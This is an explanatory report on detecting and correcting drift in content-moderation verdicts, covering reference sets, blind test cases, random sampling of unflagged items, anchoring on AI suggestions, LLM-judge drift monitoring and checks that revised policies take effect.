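NCES also compares agreement across years with agreement between scorers in the earlier year. It expects nearly 100% agreement on a simple maths question but accepts 60% on a complex piece of writing. A company could make the same comparison for its reviewers. If two reviewers in the same week agree on 85% of cases, 88% agreement between decisions made a year apart is no worse than normal.

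The reference set should contain many cases near the cut-off. In the model of drift where reviewers learn the current policy, their standard moves from 0.600 to 0.623 in ten rounds. This would change 2.3% of the verdicts if the reference cases were spread evenly over the severity scale, but 7.7% if they all lay between 0.5 and 0.8. The company also needs enough cases on each topic to check topics separately, since opposite shifts can cancel out.

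*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that the usual statistics for comparing scores over time can mislead when the sample is chosen using the old scores. Suppose half the cases in a re-review set were originally marked "violates" and half were allowed. If 10% of all cases violate the policy and reviewers make random errors on 5%, nearly a third of the original "violates" verdicts are mistakes, which reviewers will mostly correct the second time. They would then mark only 36% of the set as violations, down from 50%, even though their standard hadn't changed. Weighting the cases back to their original proportions corrects the average, though the usual margins of error may still be wrong. It is simpler to ignore the verdicts used to pick the cases and compare two later rounds with each other.

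### How a reference set wears out

Reference cases become dated, and TSPA warns that older samples may not reflect the situations reviewers now face. A two-year-old set lacks this year's slang, and an assistant's old answers may look odd next to its current ones.

Reviewers may also recognise the test cases. They can then look up the rule and take extra care, so the results will show what they can do rather than what they usually do. Experience in forensic science suggests that disguising tests can work. The Houston Forensic Science Center puts samples with known answers into its analysts' ordinary casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 of the 973 samples submitted from 2015 to 2018 and recognised only 51. The toxicology analysts knew that 5% of their caseload would be tests,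 according to Duke Law.

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* explains that a forensic laboratory needed case managers between the people who request tests and the analysts. Software already does this job in a review queue, so disguising test cases there should be easier. The main burden is reviewers' time. For a team that decides 160,000 cases a month, using 5% as test cases would take 8,000 verdicts, though a reference set would rarely need that many.

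*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference set of posts labelled by subject experts. To keep the set current, a model finds new posts unlike those already in it, the experts label them, and the company publishes the expanded set as a new version that nobody can alter. Pinterest then tests its AI labeller on the newest posts and on old versions of the set. If the labeller does worse on the newest posts, content has probably changed. If the same model and prompt do worse than before on an old version, something technical has gone wrong.

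The experts' labels can also expose an error that reviewers share. If reviewers agree with one another but not with the experts, they have probably misread the policy in the same way. But the experts' own standards may also have shifted, which would affect their newest labels. A company should therefore keep some of the original cases for as long as they still make sense.

### Telling a changed system from a changed judge

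When the average score of an AI product falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, offers a way to tell which, for products that a language model scores. It works like this:

1. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside 200 items with human scores, which never change.
2. The judge scores new output as usual, and a monitor raises an alarm if quality seems to fall.
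3. After every five new items, the current judge also scores one of the 200, picked at random.
4. A second monitor compares the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones with the gap at the start.
5. If the second monitor raises an alarm before the first, or within a set number of items after it, the method blames the judge. If only the first raises an alarm in that time, it blames the system.

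The reasoning is that a worse product can't affect scores on 200 old items, so if those scores move, the judge must have changed.

The second monitor works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and keeps betting that the gap has moved. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning 1 into 100 is at most 1%. In one of Li's datasets the judge scores five qualities, each of which could move up or down, so there are ten gamblers. The chance that any of them ever reaches 100 is at most 10%. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every observation, the common alternative, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on this dataset where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's method.

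Li simulated streams of 1,200 items from two datasets and introduced the change after item 300. Replacing one Gemini model with another as the judge raised most scores slightly, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, typically after about 500 items. But a more lenient judge could never have set off the first monitor, which detects only falling scores. Telling the original judge to be stricter was a harder test. With a wait of 300 items for the second monitor, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 120 on the other.

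In half of those runs the product had got worse too. Li designed the method to blame the judge in such cases, reasoning that nobody can trust the product's scores until the judge is fixed, so the company has to check the product again afterwards. With only 50 fixed items and a check after every 20 new items, the method wrongly blamed the system in 98 of 120 runs on the first dataset, because the first monitor raised its alarm long before the second had enough evidence. The full version costs about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything.

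Li tested only language models as judges. The same approach should work for human reviewers if they don't recognise the fixed cases. However, it pools all topics, so it would be slow to detect a change that affected only reviewers' judgments of fiction. If reviewers had learned a new standard from a drifting system, the method would correctly attribute the change to them but would not identify its source. It also assumes that the human scores are still the right standard. The Chatbot Arena correction uses unchanged models as its fixed point, so it doesn't need human scores, but it measures only how much judgments have changed, not whether they are right.

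### Sampling what the queue leaves out

A reference set shows whether reviewers' standards have moved, but it doesn't reveal violations that never reach the reviewers. To find those, a company has to review a random sample of unflagged cases and weight each one by the number of cases it represents.

| | Cases | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
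| Unflagged | 990,000 | 990 | 5 | 5,000 |

Each sampled case stands for 1,000, so the five violations stand for 5,000. The queue therefore saw 4,000 of about 9,000 violations, or 44%.

The estimate of 5,000 is very uncertain because it is based on five cases. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,600 to 11,600, so anywhere from 26% to 71% of violations may have reached the queue. To estimate the missed violations to within 20%, reviewers would have to find about 96 in the sample, which would take roughly 19,000 reviews.

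Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, use a classifier to sort unflagged posts into bands by risk, then sample more from the bands where the answer is least certain. In their simulation, this cut the number of labels needed by up to half. A bad classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, since people still judge the sample. The paper also shows why a company shouldn't rely on overall accuracy alone. A simple keyword filter was right about nearly 95% of comments but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

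Pinterest samples posts every day, and a post's chance of being picked depends on its views and risk score. Adding the risk scores put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). An AI model labels the sample at about 5% of the cost of human review. But the model can drift too, so experts have to keep checking its labels.

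Small labelling errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark one in 500 harmless cases, about two of the five violations in the table are mistakes. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

where *f* is the share of harmless cases marked as violations and *r* is the share of violations caught. With *f* at 0.2% and *r* at 90%, the estimate of missed violations falls from 5,000 to about 3,400. With so few cases, it would be easier to have an expert check all five.

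Reweighting also fails if reviewers don't finish the sample. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) gives the example of a team that reviews the highest-scoring videos first, so most of the missing verdicts are on low-scoring ones. The team can correct for this by calculating the rate separately at each score, but only if missing verdicts are otherwise unrelated to whether a video breaks the rules. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) proposes a correction for selective labels that needs a similar assumption. A random sample that reviewers finish doesn't need this assumption, because the company itself set the odds of each item being selected.

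The weights are safer for measurement than for retraining. In a training set weighted to match all traffic, those five verdicts would count for more than the 4,000 from the queue, and a mistake in any one of the five would count as 1,000 cases. A company that wants to retrain on unflagged cases should first collect many more of them, perhaps choosing them by how much the model would learn from each.

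Random sampling can't detect a change in the reviewers' standard, since they judge the sample by their current standard. Analysis Group's *YouTube’s VVR Methodology*, an outside review of how YouTube estimates the share of views that go to violating videos, examined the statistical method but not the quality of the human ratings. For AI assistants, random sampling would also reduce users' privacy, because staff would have to read conversations that nothing had flagged.

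### Verdicts before suggestions

Reviewers must decide before seeing the model's suggestion to keep it from influencing their verdicts. A company can require this on a random sample of cases, which also lets it measure anchoring. If reviewers agree with the model on 90% of cases when they see its suggestion first, and on 80% of 1,000 random cases when they don't, seeing the suggestion halves their disagreement. Given sampling error in the blind sample, the true reduction is probably between 43% and 56%.

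Letting reviewers revise their verdicts after seeing the suggestion is useful, but counting revisions would understate the suggestion's influence, because the radiologists who judged first seldom changed their diagnoses. Measuring that influence requires comparing verdicts reached before reviewers see the suggestion with verdicts on cases where it appears from the start. Software should assign cases to the two groups at random.

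Measuring the AI's influence on reviewers doesn't show whether that influence is harmful. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experts moved towards the AI's advice whether it would make their estimates better or worse. A company needs expert answers for some of the blind sample to find out whether the advice more often improves or worsens decisions in its own queue.

The evidence on having reviewers decide before they see the AI's suggestion is mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites studies in which deciding first made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also made experts less likely to use advice that was better than their own judgment. Fogliato and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, one that found marginal gains in accuracy and one that found no difference. They add that reopening a finished case takes extra mental effort. It therefore seems sensible to keep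 showing suggestions for most live decisions, if they improve accuracy, and to use blind verdicts for measurement and for as much of the retraining as the company can afford.

Auditors need protection from bias, as reviewers do. Yang, Smart and Theron of Google note in the abstract of *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) that both groups may be biased. According to the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), its second firearms examiner doesn't know what the first one found. A company could similarly hide both the reviewer's verdict and the model's from its auditors. Reviewers also need scoring that tolerates honest dissent, or they will try to guess the model's hidden suggestion.

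Blind verdicts don't change standards that reviewers have already absorbed. A reviewer who has seen the system allow fictional burglaries for a year may allow the next one even without seeing the system's decision.

### Recording verdicts and approving changes

When a company finds drift, it has to work out which verdicts caused it. It can do this only if it has recorded, for each verdict, the policy version in force, the reason given, how the case reached the queue, and whether the reviewer saw a suggestion. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues tie every expert label to a fixed version of the policy and store the sampling weights and the prompt and model versions for each day's sample.

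With such records, a company that finds new leniency about fiction can pull out the relevant verdicts, have experts judge a sample again, and leave the bad ones out of the next training set. It also has to retrain the reviewers, because in the model of drift, the original rule returns only if both the system and the reviewers are reset. After 30 rounds in that model, the system's cut-off is 0.72 and the reviewers' standard is 0.69. If the company removes the original bias and resets only the system to 0.60, the reviewers' verdicts raise its cut-off again to 0.66. If it retrains only the reviewers, both settle at 0.64.

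To prevent unapproved changes, the company should separate the power to decide cases from the power to change rules. In a precedent library like CaseLaw, a moderator who relabels one stored case can change the outcome for many later posts. The moderator could instead correct the verdict on the case itself and send the proposed library change, with a list of the posts it would affect, to a named person responsible for the policy.

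That person needs to see what the change does to representative cases. At Pinterest, experts relabel the whole reference set under the new guidelines. Tian and colleagues then chart how many posts move from one label to another before they change any reviewer's instructions or model. But Pinterest deliberately fills the set with rare and difficult posts, so the company would have to reweight the results to show how common each change is in ordinary use.

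The comparison should also use the last approved version as its baseline. In the model of drift, no single round moves the policy by more than 0.01, so an approver who saw only the latest step could reasonably accept every step on the way to 0.72.

Approval takes time, and reviewers who wait too long for an answer make up their own rules, as Facebook's moderators did about "premature" deaths. One solution is to let a senior reviewer issue a temporary rule that expires after a month unless the policy's owner approves it.

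### Checking that a new rule takes effect

After a company deliberately revises a rule, it still has to check whether its models and reviewers follow the new version. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for AI models that screen images. The test pairs each of 265 images with an average of seven or eight sets of policies, and nearly every image breaks some sets but not others. A medical policy might allow a nude image that a family policy blocks. A model that only recognises nudity will give the same answer under both policies and get one of them wrong.

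Their Policy Shift Score gives credit only when a model correctly changes its verdict on the same image as the policy changes.

| | Accuracy | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78% | 72.1 |
| People | 89% | not reported |

Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety model, hardly responded to the policy. PolicyShiftGuard did much better because Song and colleagues trained it on pairs in which the image stayed the same and the policy changed. Its accuracy still fell from 86% on familiar kinds of policy to 70% on new ones, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 78%. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the scores for general-purpose models are probably out of date. A company can still run this kind of test on any model it uses.

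The same pairs would work for human reviewers. After a revision, the company could add cases to the queue whose verdicts should change, along with similar ones whose verdicts should not, and compare the results by office. This would show whether a team had missed the training update, or had applied the new rule too broadly and begun to allow everything with a fictional frame. Writing the pairs takes expert time, and they test only the distinctions their writers thought to include.

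Even a new prompt needs to be checked against a reference set. On Pinterest's reference set for adult content, the share of posts GPT-5 flagged was 6 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's with one prompt and 15 points higher with another. Tian and colleagues had written the two prompts for different aims, but a company that switched between them without testing would have substantially shifted its cut-off for flagging posts without changing its policy.

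### The objection that references freeze old mistakes

A fixed reference set can make a mistake permanent. If the experts who labelled the set misread the exception for fiction, reviewers who later read it correctly will appear to have drifted, and a company that retrains them will restore the error. Even a correct set may stop matching what the company wants from its policy.

*NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (Shepard, 2022) describes a conflict that the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has faced for decades. A test has to stay the same to measure change, but an old test may no longer cover what schools teach. Many US states had begun to teach fewer maths topics in more depth, while NAEP kept its old balance of topics. When a researcher reweighted the 2017 results for nine urban districts to match their own states' tests, scores for nine- and ten-year-olds rose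 in all nine, by 1.1 to 4.6 points, which showed that the unchanged test had hidden some of the progress.

A reference set shows only that verdicts have changed, so people still have to decide whether the change was right. If the new interpretation of the policy is better, the policy's owner can adopt it openly, have experts relabel the affected cases, and keep the old labels beside the new ones. Later comparisons then use the new labels as the baseline, and anyone can see when the rule changed and by how much.

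NAEP links old and new tests with bridge studies, in which randomly chosen groups of students take the old test, the new test or a mixture. A company could similarly have comparable groups of reviewers apply the old and new rules to the same cases for a month. Nearly all bridge studies have found the two tests similar enough to continue the old trend, but Shepard warns that these studies may miss real differences, partly because the new test reuses many old questions and partly because teaching takes years to catch up. Shepard therefore wants NAEP's governing board to base its decision about when to start a new trend mainly on what it meant to change, and to make smaller, more frequent revisions. A small average difference between two review rules also doesn't prove that they are the same, especially if they differ on only one topic.

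A reference set of labeled cases is unreliable for detecting drift if its labels are too easy to change. A team under pressure could relabel the cases whenever they showed drift, which would hide the drift without stopping it. Changing a reference label should therefore require the same approval as changing the rule, from someone whose own performance isn't judged by the result.
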